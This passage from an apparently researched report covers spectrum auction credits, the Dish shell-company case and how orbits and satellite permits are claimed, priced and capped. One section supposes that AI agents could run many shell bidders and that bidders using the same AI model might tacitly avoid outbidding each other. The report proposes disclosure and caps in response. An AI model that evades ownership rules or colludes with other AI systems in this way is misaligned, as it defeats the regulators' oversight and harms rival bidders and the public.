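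Caps suit things that people use themselves. Beijing bars car owners from its lottery, although a second driver in the same household may enter. Caps work less well for businesses that need many plots or licences to provide a service. A cap also has to cover resale, or Bo could buy the other plots the next day.

A reserved share keeps part of the supply for a particular group, such as people below a certain income. Prices work better inside such a group because its members have more similar means, so differences in their bids reflect need more closely. The group has to be fairly narrow, though. In the Netherlands, 34% of households live in subsidised housing, and some of them can afford much more than others. For a group that broad, Akbarpour and colleagues recommend allocating the most basic homes by lottery at a low price and charging prices that rise with quality for the better ones.

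### Discounts for small bidders

Bidding credits let some bidders pay less than they bid. With a 25% credit, a small firm that can pay 80 can bid up to about 107. If the best rival stops at 100, the small firm wins and pays 75, so the public collects 25 less than the winning bid. Credits can also raise revenue. If the rival would go up to 150, it still wins, but the small firm's higher bids raise the rival's price from 80 to about 107.

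Credits can't close a very large gap in wealth. Ann would need a discount of more than 99% to outbid Bo.

Discounts for small firms also give large firms a reason to look small. In its 2014–15 auction, the FCC offered a 25% discount to firms with average yearly revenue of up to $15 million. Two new companies with almost no revenue, Northstar and SNR, won 43.5% of the licences with bids of $13.3 billion and claimed about $3.3 billion in discounts. Dish, the satellite broadcaster, owned 85% of each.

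In *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Millett (2022) describes how little control the two companies had over their own business. Dish financed about 98% of their winning bids and coordinated its bidding with theirs. They could not pay any employee more than $200,000 a year without Dish's permission. They had a single 30-day period to sell themselves to Dish. If they refused, billions of dollars of debt would fall due within two years, and Dish could stop them from selling to anyone else.

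FCC rules count the revenue of whoever controls a bidder in practice as part of the bidder's own. The agency applied a six-part test from a 1963 case, which considers factors such as who controls daily operations and major policy decisions. It found that Dish controlled both companies and refused the credits in August 2015. The companies then paid full price for some licences and defaulted on others. In 2017 a court agreed that Dish was in control but ordered the FCC to let the companies try to fix their contracts. The same court upheld a second refusal in 2022.

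The licences that the FCC resold in June 2026 had sat idle for so long partly because the claim for credits failed. Dish had won most of them through the two companies, according to Fierce Network's *AWS-3 auction concludes, topping $3.5B*.

Credits did no such damage in 2026, but they achieved little. The FCC's *Bidder Summary* (2026) shows that two small firms used them to win one licence each. The discounts totalled $541,250 in an auction that raised $3.57 billion.

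### When AI runs the bidder

Dish needed managers and lawyers to set up two small companies. With AI agents, a large firm could set up hundreds, each with its own accounts, business plan and bidding strategy. The FCC's 1963 test would be hard to apply to them. If an AI system runs a company's daily operations and makes its policy decisions, it is unclear whether the system's supplier or the author of its instructions controls the company.

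The funding would be easier to trace. Dish's 98% share of the financing and the terms of the forced sale would have been just as revealing if software had run Northstar. A regulator could count the revenue of a bidder's main funders as the bidder's own, whether people or software manage the bidder. This rule would also exclude some independent firms, since small companies often need a large investor to afford spectrum.

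The FCC treated the failure of Northstar and SNR to compete with each other as a sign that Dish controlled both. If many firms used the same AI model to bid, they might also avoid outbidding one another, even without an agreement or a common owner. An auctioneer could require bidders to disclose which system sets their bids, and could apply a single cap to all the firms that use the same system.

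The argument for charging firms the full price is stronger if AI runs them. A discount for a small family business may help people who have little, but a discount for a company with no staff goes to its owners, who would mostly be very rich already if the forecast of extreme wealth concentration is right.

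## How are orbits claimed today?

A company that wants an orbit has its national regulator file a claim with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that records countries' claims to frequencies and orbits. Earlier claims take priority over later ones, and there is no auction or lottery. Governments designed this system when satellites were few, large and expensive, but applicants now use it to claim room for hundreds of thousands of satellites at a time.

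### What is scarce in orbit

A satellite 35,786 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stay still, and a fixed dish can point at it for years. This geostationary ring is about 265,000 kilometres long, which leaves plenty of room to avoid collisions. Interference limits how many satellites it can hold, because a dish aimed at one satellite also picks up its neighbours if they use the same frequencies. If satellites in the same band need two degrees between them, the ring has room for 180, and satellites in many of those positions would cover mostly ocean.

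A satellite in low orbit, up to about 2,000 kilometres high, crosses the sky in minutes, so continuous service takes a fleet. Two companies can use the same frequencies except when their satellites line up as seen from a customer's dish. Then one of them has to switch to another satellite or another part of the band.

Low orbit also runs short of room for satellites to fly safely. If an operator spread 167,000 satellites evenly over a shell 600 kilometres up, each would be about 60 kilometres from its neighbours, a distance it would cover in eight seconds. The operator can keep its own fleet in formation, but a dead satellite or another company's fleet may not follow it. SpaceX's planned data-centre satellites are also 70 to 75 metres long, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

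Data centres work best in constant sunlight, which narrows the choice of orbits further. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns the plane of an orbit. At the right tilt, about 98 degrees to the equator at an altitude of 600 kilometres, the plane turns exactly once a year and so keeps the same angle to the Sun. A satellite in one of these sun-synchronous orbits is in sunlight almost all the time if it follows the line between day and night. But only one tilt works at each altitude, and only orbits close to the day–night line get this much light.

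### Use without ownership

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no country can make any part of space its own, whether by claiming sovereignty or "by means of use or occupation". More than 110 countries have joined, including all the main space powers. A company that keeps satellites in an orbital shell for fifty years therefore owns the satellites but not the shell, whereas a settler under the Homestead Act could gain ownership of a plot by farming it for five years.

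The treaty also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, which is one reason companies need national licences. Governments must also act with "due regard" to other countries' interests. Some lawyers argue that a company has in practice appropriated a shell if it fills it so completely that nobody else can safely enter. Others reply that the company claims no sovereignty and that every satellite keeps others out of some small space. No international court has settled the point.

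### How a filing becomes a right

The regulator's file lists the satellites' planned orbits, frequencies, signal power and service areas. The ITU checks the file against its rules and publishes it. Other countries then have four months to report that the new system could interfere with theirs.

In the next stage, called coordination, the applicant's government negotiates with countries that filed earlier and might suffer interference. Their engineers may agree to divide a band, reduce power or keep a beam away from some region. If the talks fail, the applicant can often still go ahead, but it must stop transmitting if it interferes with the earlier system.

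Finally, the ITU enters the frequencies and their associated orbits in its master register, which gives them international recognition. The operator has seven years from the filing to put a satellite in the orbit and keep it there for 90 days, or the claim lapses. After that, it can keep the claim indefinitely by replacing satellites as they wear out.

An operator that files first can therefore have priority over one that launches first. Suppose Alpha files in January 2026 and Beta files in June. Beta launches in 2028 and signs up customers. If Alpha launches in December 2032, it is still within the seven years allowed after filing, and Beta must adjust its network to protect Alpha's.

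The ITU cannot punish anyone who ignores the register. It also doesn't check whether satellites might collide, since its job is to prevent radio interference.

### Tonga's paper satellites

Starting in 1988, Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people that had no satellites, filed for 16 geostationary positions between Asia and America. Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that then ran most international satellite links, objected that Tonga wanted to trade the positions rather than use them. Tonga eventually settled for six, and a company majority-owned by the king's daughter leased them out.

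Tonga reportedly asked about $2 million a year for each orbital position. At 5% interest, that income would be worth $40 million if it continued forever, and the claim had cost little more than the paperwork. In 1993 an Indonesian company moved a satellite into one of Tonga's positions, and the two sides had to negotiate a settlement because nobody could force the satellite out.

Engineers call a filing with no real satellite behind it a paper satellite. Tonga's filings were no worse than many from richer countries, and the rent at least went to a poor country, although mostly to a few people in it. But genuine operators had to coordinate with every paper satellite filed before theirs. In 1997 governments cut the time limit for putting a satellite into use from nine years to seven and made applicants name their satellite maker and launch company. Proof of a contract is harder to fake than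 a form, much as a deposit screens out speculators in the queue for electricity better than paperwork does.

### A slot for every country

Allocating orbits first come, first served favours countries that already have rockets and engineers. In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and other countries on the equator claimed the stretches of the geostationary ring above their territory. They argued that the ring exists only because of the Earth's gravity, so it was not part of outer space and the Outer Space Treaty did not apply. Hardly anyone else accepted this, because gravity holds every satellite, and the Moon, in orbit. Colombia's constitution still lists its segment of the ring as part of the country.

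The equatorial countries had more success with the more modest argument that the good positions would be gone before poorer countries could use them. At conferences in 1985 and 1988, ITU members agreed to reserve each country a geostationary position in certain frequency bands, with enough capacity to cover its territory. These reservations don't expire, even if the country never launches anything.

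Reservations protect latecomers but leave capacity idle, because a satellite that serves only one small country rarely pays for itself. Each country gets the same basic entitlement, whether it has 100,000 people or 100 million. Reserved positions can also lose their value. In 2019 the ITU gave dozens of developing countries first choice of new positions for television satellites because other countries' systems had degraded their old ones. Low orbit has no reservations.

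### Deadlines for constellations

Until 2019, one satellite was enough to secure a claim for a whole constellation. ITU members then added milestones for the main broadband frequencies. An operator must have 10% of its satellites in place within nine years of filing, 50% within twelve and all of them within fourteen. If an operator falls short, the ITU cuts its claim to ten times the number of satellites in place at the 10% stage, or twice the number in place at the 50% stage.

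Chinese organisations have filed for about 244,000 satellites. Most are in two constellations of 96,714 each, CTC-1 and CTC-2, which a newly founded radio institute filed for at the end of December 2025. To keep its full claim, the institute must have one satellite from each constellation in orbit by the end of 2032 and about 9,700 from each by the end of 2034. If it has only 2,000 from one of them by then, its claim for that constellation shrinks to 20,000.

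The milestones make a large empty claim hard to keep forever, but they require almost no launches for years. One satellite can hold a claim to orbits for 96,714 until the ninth year. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021 on behalf of a start-up. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Andrew Falle and colleagues reported that filings made between 2017 and 2022 covered more than a million satellites. Many operators will never launch most of the satellites they file for, but others have to plan around those filings.

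### The FCC approves a million satellites

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 to operate up to a million satellites as data centres, a project it calls Starmind. About 17,000 satellites were in orbit at the time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). The FCC approved the plan on 25 November, with conditions. It had been more cautious that January with Starlink, SpaceX's broadband network, when it authorised a total of 15,000 of the nearly 30,000 second-generation satellites SpaceX wanted and put off deciding on the rest.

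Starmind's satellites may use six shells between 500 and 1,002 kilometres. SpaceX had asked for altitudes of up to 2,000 kilometres, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital* (2026).

The satellites will communicate mainly by laser, through the Starlink network. SpaceX may use 18.8–19.3 GHz (down) and 28.6–29.1 GHz (up) only as a backup for tracking and controlling them. It can't claim protection from other operators' interference, and it must stop transmitting at once if it causes harmful interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

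The ITU and the FCC influence who uses an orbit because satellites need radio frequencies. Lasers weaken this system for sharing out orbits, since the ITU's radio rules stop at 3,000 GHz, far below the frequency of laser light, and the FCC doesn't license lasers. The ITU and FCC's influence over Starmind therefore depends on its backup radio link.

SpaceX must meet four deadlines to keep its full licence. These match the ITU's milestones, except that they are counted from the date of the licence rather than the filing. The FCC set much tighter deadlines when it licensed Amazon's broadband constellation in 2020.

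| Satellites operating | ITU, years after filing | Starmind, years after licence | Amazon, years after licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 7 (2033) | – |
| 10% | 9 | 9 (2035) | – |
| 50% | 12 | 12 (2038) | 6 (2026) |
| 100% | 14 | 14 (2040) | 9 (2029) |

The FCC's standard terms had given operators six years to deploy half of their satellites and nine to deploy the rest, although the agency rewrote its satellite licensing rules in July 2026. It did not always enforce these deadlines. In June 2026 it waived Amazon's deadline for deploying half of its 3,232 satellites. The waiver carried a 20-month spectrum penalty that helped Starlink, according to Space Daily's *The FCC just gave Amazon a pass on its Kuiper deadline* (2026).

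Starmind's later deadlines are still hard to meet. SpaceX has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit after seven years of launching Starlink, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). It would need nine times that number for Starmind alone by November 2035, another 400,000 in the next three years, and 500,000 more in the two years after that.

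Newsweek found nothing in the authorisation on whether SpaceX must launch all one million satellites. The FCC has usually punished a missed deadline by cutting the licence to the number of satellites in operation. If it does the same here, SpaceX risks losing only the unused part of its claim. The licence lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works, so if SpaceX waits until the last moment to do so, the licence will run until late 2048.

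### Dead satellites and bright skies

An operator can give up its claim to an orbit and still leave satellites in that orbit. A dead satellite at 500 kilometres usually falls back to Earth within a few years, but one at 1,000 kilometres can stay up for centuries. The FCC normally requires operators to bring satellites down within five years of the end of their missions.

The FCC deferred SpaceX's request to leave some of its higher satellites in disposal orbits around the Earth or send them into orbit around the Sun. It accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two shells below 600 kilometres, but SpaceX must submit a final plan and get its licence modified before it can use the other four, which start at 686 kilometres, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). The headline figure of a million satellites therefore includes some that SpaceX can't yet launch.

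If each satellite lasted five years, about 550 from a full constellation would fall into the atmosphere each day. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, asked the FCC to assess the effects of so many launches and re-entries. Astronomers fear that the satellites will spoil telescope images. The FCC answered that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, as Smith (2026) reported in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*.

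The FCC is a communications regulator, so this is a defensible reading of its powers. But the American Astronomical Society pointed out that no other licensing agency can take these concerns into account. So SpaceX gets the benefit of the orbit, and nobody weighs that against the harm to people who use the sky in other ways.

### Amazon's objection and SpaceX's answer

Amazon asked the FCC to reject the application, arguing that SpaceX had given too little detail for anyone to judge the risk of collisions and that the plan was closer to a placeholder than a project. According to the notice that the FCC (2026) published in February, the application described Starmind as a "first step" towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power. Recent launch rates also support Amazon's complaint about speed. The whole world launched roughly 4,500 satellites in 2025, and launching a million at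 that rate would take more than 200 years.

Amazon is a competitor, and its own constellation was badly behind schedule when it objected. In the same month, Blue Origin, the rocket company of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, applied for up to 51,600 data-centre satellites of its own. These facts suggest Amazon was worried about being shut out as well as about safety, though they don't make its objection wrong.

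SpaceX responded to the charge of hoarding by arguing that it "could not preclude other operators" from the band because it had asked for no protection from interference. It gave the same reason for requesting an exemption from the FCC's processing rounds, in which rival constellations apply for the same frequencies together and share them. It also cited an FCC proposal to drop bonds and construction deadlines for systems like this one. In its reply to the objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX said it needed the satellites to meet "surging demand for AI computing capacity".

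The answer is convincing for spectrum, because SpaceX has to work around any other operator that wants to use those frequencies. But it doesn't address physical room. If the sunlit part of a shell can safely hold 50,000 satellites and SpaceX puts 45,000 there, a rival has room for only 5,000, whatever frequencies it uses. The FCC eventually imposed deadlines, which limit how long SpaceX can hold an unused claim, but it set no limit on SpaceX's share of any shell.

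### Homesteading now, grandfathering later

The system is mostly homesteading. Whoever files first gets the claim, claims cost little, and holders keep them by using them. The system also encourages operators to claim too early, by filing before they have a design and launching before they have customers. As with land, cheap AI labour would probably lead them to do both even earlier.

Claiming space in an orbital shell is closer to pure homesteading than claiming frequencies is, because no authority allocates the space. A newcomer has to show its regulator that it can avoid the satellites already there, so whoever arrives first gets priority without any formal right. Satellite operators also face no general cap on how much space they take up, unlike homesteaders, who could claim only 160 acres.

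Grandfathering has played a smaller part, and governments have limited it. Operators kept their existing satellites when the ITU reserved positions for every country. The FCC long made newer constellations protect the signals of older ones, but decided in 2023 to end this protection after ten years.

That could change if governments ever cap the number of satellites. They would then have to decide whether to cap satellites in orbit or licensed satellites. SpaceX would have a strong position if the cap applied to satellites in orbit and an overwhelming one if it applied to licensed satellites. According to Smith, nine companies have announced orbital data centres. Five of them are American and will need the FCC's approval, which only SpaceX has so far.

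### Sites on the Moon

The same question arises on the Moon, where a few ridges near the south pole get sunlight most of the time and lie close to craters that contain ice. The Outer Space Treaty prevents anyone from owning the ridges. But a 2015 US law lets US citizens own and sell the resources they extract in space, much as a fishing crew owns its catch but not the sea. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Critics say that the right to remove everything of value from a site amounts to owning it.

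The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States launched in 2020 and more than 60 countries have signed, provide for safety zones. A country operating on the Moon announces the area where others' activity could cause harmful interference, and others are expected to consult it before entering. The zones are supposed to be temporary and no larger than necessary, and they do not give the country ownership of the land. Still, NASA has recommended that landers stay two kilometres from the Apollo sites to avoid blasting them with dust. A zone of that radius covers about 12.6 square kilometres, enough to include an entire narrow ridge. If robots can keep a small station running there for decades, whoever arrives first could hold the site indefinitely. China and Russia, which plan their own base near the south pole, have not signed.

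## Could orbits be auctioned, taxed or shared out equally?

Satellite operators pay for satellites and rockets, but not for the orbital space they occupy. Each extra satellite makes a collision a little more likely for everyone else in the same orbital shell, and its operator has no reason to take that added risk into account. SpaceX's satellites already manoeuvre constantly to avoid collisions, doing so 148,696 times in six months, according to *New Avenues of Space Sustainability* (2026).

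### Why free entry puts up too many satellites

Suppose a satellite costs $1 million, lasts five years and earns $300,000 a year. Interest at 5% costs $50,000 a year and depreciation costs $200,000, which leaves $50,000 a year before any losses from collisions. Suppose also that each satellite in the shell adds 0.001 percentage points to every satellite's yearly risk of being destroyed in a collision.

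| Satellites in the shell | Yearly risk of loss | Profit per satellite | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2.5% | $25,000 | $62.5 million |
| 4,000 | 4% | $10,000 | $40 million |
| 5,000 | 5% | 0 | 0 |

Firms keep launching satellites as long as one more earns a profit, so the fleet grows to 5,000, where the profit falls to zero. At 4,000 satellites, one more still earns $10,000 a year, but it costs the others about $10 each, or $40,000 in total. This loss of rent, here through collisions, is called rent dissipation.

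Rao, Moretto and colleagues (2023), in *OPUS*, a model that combines the physics of debris with operators' profits, write the point at which launches stop as

R − r − μ − P − τ = 0

R is a satellite's yearly revenue as a share of its cost, r is the interest rate, μ is the share of satellites that wear out each year, P is the collision risk and τ is a fee. Without a fee, companies in the example keep adding satellites until the collision risk reaches 5%, because 30% − 5% − 20% − 5% = 0. The right fee equals the harm that one more satellite does to the others at the best fleet size, which is 2,500 satellites. At $10 of harm to each, the fee is $25,000, or 2.5% of a satellite's cost. The fleet then stops growing at 2,500, because 30% − 5% − 20% − 2.5% − 2.5% = 0.

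This fee works by reducing the number of satellites launched, whereas a land value tax leaves the use of a site unchanged. It also collects the whole $62.5 million, so operators are no better off than under free entry. The gain goes to whoever receives the fee, which helps explain why the industry might resist a fee that would make orbits more valuable.

Cleaning up debris doesn't solve the problem. If it halved the risk that each satellite adds, firms would launch until there were 10,000 satellites and the risk was 5% again. If robots instead cut the cost of a satellite to $900,000 and its revenue stayed the same, the fleet would grow to about 8,300 and the risk would rise to 8.3%, because operators lose less money when a cheap satellite is destroyed.

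### What a fee might be worth

The best-known estimate of an optimal orbital fee comes from Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020), in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*. They fitted a model to satellite and debris counts up to 2017 and industry revenues and costs up to 2015, then compared free entry with charging the fee that would maximize the total value of the fleet. That fee starts at about $14,900 per satellite per year in 2020 and rises by roughly 14% a year, to about $235,000 in 2040. These amounts are 0.7% and 11% of an average satellite's yearly profit in 2015.

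The fee would raise the long-run value of the satellite industry from about $600 billion to about $3 trillion, a gain equivalent to about $120 billion a year for ever. That value is measured before the fee is deducted, so much of it would go to governments. Free removal of half of all debris every year would recover at most 9.5% of the value lost to free entry, and in some cases would slightly increase the loss by attracting more launches.

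The study describes its results as accurate only to an order of magnitude. It assumes that debris never collides with other debris, which rules out a runaway chain of collisions and probably understates the benefit of a fee. It also assumes that every operator follows the old guideline of removing satellites within 25 years. The data predate the large constellations, and the fee is probably too high for small satellites, according to the study.

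OPUS compared a fee with the FCC's current rule, which normally requires operators to remove dead satellites within five years. It simulated 35 years from July 2022, with two constellations with fixed launch plans and many small operators who launched wherever they could make a profit. The fee scenario allowed 25 years for removal but charged each small operator half the expected yearly cost of losing its satellite in a collision.

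The fee led to less dangerous debris than the five-year rule, and the economic benefit was similar, though higher with the fee at the beginning and end. A five-year rule pushes operators into low orbits, where satellites fall quickly, even while higher orbits are nearly empty. The fee let operators use the higher orbits until those filled up. But the researchers had to guess several costs and revenues, and present the results only as a demonstration of the model.

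None of these results covers a million satellites. The constellations in OPUS have 3,000 and 300 satellites, and the 2020 study used data from when there were about 2,000 in all. Applying its 2040 fee to SpaceX's million data-centre satellites would give $235 billion a year, but that number means little because the model was never fitted to a fleet of that size.

The right fee also depends on the size of the owner's fleet. If one company owned 2,000 of the 2,500 satellites in the example, an extra one would cost it $20,000 in added risk to its own fleet and cost others $5,000, so the company should pay a fee of $5,000. It would be careful with its own satellites, but it could still crowd out rivals. *Oligopoly competition between satellite constellations will reduce economic welfare from orbit use* models two competing constellations, using data on Starlink and OneWeb. It finds that optimally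 regulated public utilities could raise the yearly benefit from such constellations by up to 12%.

### Fees set by rival countries

A country that charges its own operators may drive them abroad, as shipowners use flags of convenience to register ships in countries with lax rules. Jain and Rao (2022), in *International cooperation and competition in orbit-use management*, modelled countries that compete in this way. Each country can impose costs on any satellite company, domestic or foreign, as a condition of selling to its residents.

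When one country's fleet faces a higher charge, it shrinks, and other fleets grow to fill some of the space. The total number of satellites still falls, because launching more gets more expensive for the other fleets, so such charges help even without a treaty. If there is enough old debris in orbit, every country gains by charging every fleet. The charges also give countries more reason to stay in a treaty to limit debris.

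Flags of convenience work less well in orbit than at sea. A fishing boat registered in a country with lax rules can sell its catch at the world price, but a satellite company needs French permission to sell broadband in France, wherever it is registered. Requiring permission works less well against data centres in orbit. A satellite could send an AI system's answers to a ground station in one country, and ordinary cables could then carry them to customers anywhere. A government could refuse to license a ground station on its own territory, but it would have trouble telling which answers arriving by cable came from orbit.

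Jain and Rao's model also assumes that no country's fleet is so profitable that it crowds out all the others, which might not hold if there were a million American satellites in orbit.

### Selling what no state owns

The ORBIT Act of 2000 bars the United States from auctioning most orbits. It forbids the FCC to auction orbital locations or spectrum for international or global satellite services, and requires the president to oppose such auctions at the ITU. *Communications Convergence, Spectrum Use and Regulatory Constraints* (Webbink, 2001), written by an FCC economist in a personal capacity, explains the reasoning.

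Supporters of the ban worried about separate auctions in many countries. Suppose a global satellite system is worth 100 to its operator, but only if it can serve all ten countries. After the operator has paid 5 in each of nine countries, the tenth could demand almost 100, because the operator cannot recover the 45 it has already spent. An operator that expects this may never bid. Satellite companies also supported the ban because it spared them from paying at home.

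Webbink thought the companies had misjudged their own interests. Congress likes auction revenue, so if the FCC can auction a band for phone networks but not for satellites, it will face pressure to give the band to phone companies. The later C-band auction fits this prediction, although phone companies might have outbid satellite operators in an open auction too. Webbink urged Congress to repeal the ban, arguing that countries could deal with hold-outs in other ways. Brazil, Mexico and Australia had already held or planned auctions for domestic satellite services.

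Repeal would leave unclear what a government could sell. The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming any part of space. Rao, Burgess and Kaffine point out that the treaty does not mention private property, which might leave room for tradable permits. Critics could reply that a private title is worth little unless some state enforces it, and that enforcing it against foreigners would look much like claiming the orbit.

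A government does control its own licences and market. National regulators decide who may use the positions that the ITU records, and some auction the frequencies needed to reach their residents (Rao and Szumilo, 2026, *Competitive satellite placement and the economic geography of the geostationary orbit*). Other researchers have proposed making market access depend on good conduct in orbit, comparing this to the way ports inspect foreign ships, whatever their flag.

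The United States could therefore auction the right to serve American customers from a shell, or charge a yearly fee for it. To avoid the hold-out problem, several countries could sell access together or agree on a price. A group of Pacific island countries does this with tuna, where each leases fishing days in its own waters for no less than a common minimum price. Rao, Burgess and Kaffine add that each country could keep the orbital fees it collects without any loss of efficiency, as long as all of them charge the same rate. Countries would then have to agree only on the rate, but most of the money would go to countries that already have satellites.

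### How many satellites are too many?

Governments could instead cap the number of satellites and let operators trade permits. The European Southern Observatory, which runs large telescopes in Chile, reports in *Beyond the limit* (2026) on a study that recommends no more than 100,000 satellites, all too faint to see with the naked eye. Companies and governments have proposed more than 1.7 million.

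The astronomer Olivier Hainaut, who wrote the study, calculated how much satellite constellations would brighten the night sky and would prefer a limit of 50,000 satellites, according to HotHardware's *SpaceX's Million Satellite Plan Could Wreck Ground-Based Astronomy, ESO Study Warns*. ESO and two astronomical societies used the findings in their responses to FCC applications.

ESO's limit protects telescopes, and a limit based on collisions could be far higher. *The Capacity of Low Earth Orbit Computed using Source-sink Modeling* (D'Ambrosio, Lifson and Linares, 2022) estimates that low Earth orbit could hold at most about 12.6 million satellites with both their number and the amount of debris staying stable. This is best read as a theoretical ceiling, and it predates plans for satellites 70 metres long, which are much easier to hit.

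The number also depends on altitude. A later study, *Stable and Sustainable Orbital Capacity Solutions in Low Earth Orbit*, finds that higher shells can hold fewer satellites, and that even a few high satellites can greatly reduce the total. A single worldwide cap would count every satellite equally, whatever its altitude. A permit system could instead require several permits for a satellite at 1,000 kilometres and one for a satellite at 500.

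*Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) defines a shell's capacity by the number of launches it can sustain each year. In its simplified model, satellites dodge debris less reliably as debris builds up, so a shell can flip from low to high debris. In one example, launches must fall 26% below the tipping point to reverse the flip. If satellites dodge more reliably, the shell can take about 27% more launches before it flips, but reversing the flip then takes a 39% cut.

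Debris also builds up with a delay after launches pass the tipping point, so a regulator who waits for a rise in debris will act too late. Launches are growing fast, from 2,695 satellites in 2024 to 4,434 in 2025. Gopalan and Honnappa suggest limits on launches that tighten automatically as debris increases.

A tipping point strengthens the case for a cap over a fee. Suppose each satellite in the first example starts earning $350,000 a year instead of $300,000, perhaps because of demand for AI. The best fleet is now 5,000. If the fee stays at $25,000, firms launch until there are 7,500, while a cap that stays at 2,500 keeps the fleet from growing. Either mistake costs $62.5 million a year. But if the shell's tipping point is 6,000 satellites, the fee leads to disaster, while the cap only leaves some room unused.

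If governments cap the number of satellites, they must decide who gets the permits. If they gave a free permit to each existing satellite, SpaceX would receive more than 11,000. They could instead sell permits that last five years, about as long as a Starlink satellite. Under a cap of 100,000, about 20,000 permits would come up for sale each year, and newcomers could bid for them.

If satellites last five years, the 2025 launch rate would keep only about 22,000 in orbit, so permits would cost almost nothing at first. Governments might agree on a cap more easily while it costs operators so little. SpaceX would still have a strong reason to oppose a cap, since its licence is worth more without one.

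### Equal shares for countries

Dividing 100,000 permits equally among the 193 members of the United Nations would give each about 518. If permits rented for $235,000 a year, the 2020 study's fee for 2040, each country could earn about $122 million a year. The income per person would be very unequal, at more than $1,000 in Tonga and about 8 cents in India. Dividing the permits by population instead would give Tonga one permit and India nearly 18,000.

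Sharing the money equally among people would be fairer, but each person would get little. All 100,000 permits at that price would bring in $23.5 billion a year, about $3 for each person on Earth.

The ITU reserves geostationary positions for each country. When a country doesn't use its share, the capacity sits idle, and other countries' systems can degrade it. The positions were also never equally valuable. Rao and Szumilo found that the number of commercial satellites over a longitude rises in proportion to the income of the people a satellite there can reach. In 2021, 321 commercial satellites occupied only 189 of the ring's 360 degrees of longitude, with long gaps over the oceans. A country surrounded by poor neighbours may hold a reservation that no company would pay much for.

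Countries without satellites could lease out their shares instead of leaving them idle. If Kenya has 518 permits and no satellites, a company could rent them for five years, and Kenya could use the permits itself later. The risk, as in Tonga, is that a few people in government keep the rent.

### Military satellites, small firms and newcomers

Armed forces are unlikely to pay for permits or explain what their satellites do. At the end of 2018, 430 of the 1,957 active satellites had acknowledged military users. If governments exempt military satellites, some operators will describe commercial satellites as military, and many satellites do have both uses. Rao, Burgess and Kaffine would charge commercial operators and watch for satellites being reclassified as exempt. Commercial operators should still pay for the risk they impose on military satellites.

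Military rivalry is a harder problem. Jain and Rao acknowledge that they left it out, and that a country might welcome damage to a rival's satellites. They also note that a country whose forces depend on satellites has a strong reason to keep orbits clean. The leading space powers depend heavily on satellites, so some cooperation seems possible, but they probably wouldn't agree to inspections of one another's military fleets.

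A fee at the right level deters only satellites that would cost others more than they earn, though companies may object that it would deter investment. A flat fee would hit small satellites hard, even though they do less damage. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) proposes basing the fee on risk, judged by a satellite's mass, its altitude, how long it will stay up, whether it can steer, and how reliably its operator removes old satellites. Operators would pay little for spacecraft at 550 kilometres. They could also post a deposit, much as data centres do in the queue for electricity, and get it back when the satellite comes down.

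A fee charged at launch can put newcomers at a disadvantage because it falls only on new satellites, and it encourages existing operators to keep old ones up for longer. A yearly fee on every satellite in orbit treats old and new alike, and governments can raise it after an accident to persuade operators to bring satellites down. Some latecomers may still be unable to pay, but the present system can shut them out too, because early arrivals can fill an orbital shell without paying for it.

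### Asking the International Court of Justice

People who live outside the licensing country have no obvious place to object to large satellite constellations. Pultarova (2026) writes in *Private companies could ruin the night sky for the entire world* that the FCC can approve projects that change the sky everywhere, and that international space law has no means of stopping them. A 1972 treaty makes countries liable for damage their satellites cause, but it is hard to trace a small fragment to its owner, and the treaty was not written to address bright skies.

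The Outer Space Institute, a research group based at the University of British Columbia, wants the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on countries' responsibilities for light and radio pollution from orbit. The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can veto the request, whereas the UN's committee on outer space works by consensus.

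The Court's July 2025 opinion on climate change shows what such a request might achieve. The opinion was not binding, but the Court concluded that existing law imposes duties on every country, and experts expected the opinion to influence courts and negotiations (MacNamara, 2025, *World court climate ruling*). *Millions of satellites orbiting Earth?* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that an opinion on satellites could likewise help people who bring cases in national courts.

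The request concerns pollution, so the Court would not decide who gets an orbit or who receives the rent. But if it found that countries must prevent serious harm from the satellites they license, regulators would find it harder to disclaim responsibility for the night sky, and there would be a legal as well as a scientific argument for a cap like ESO's.
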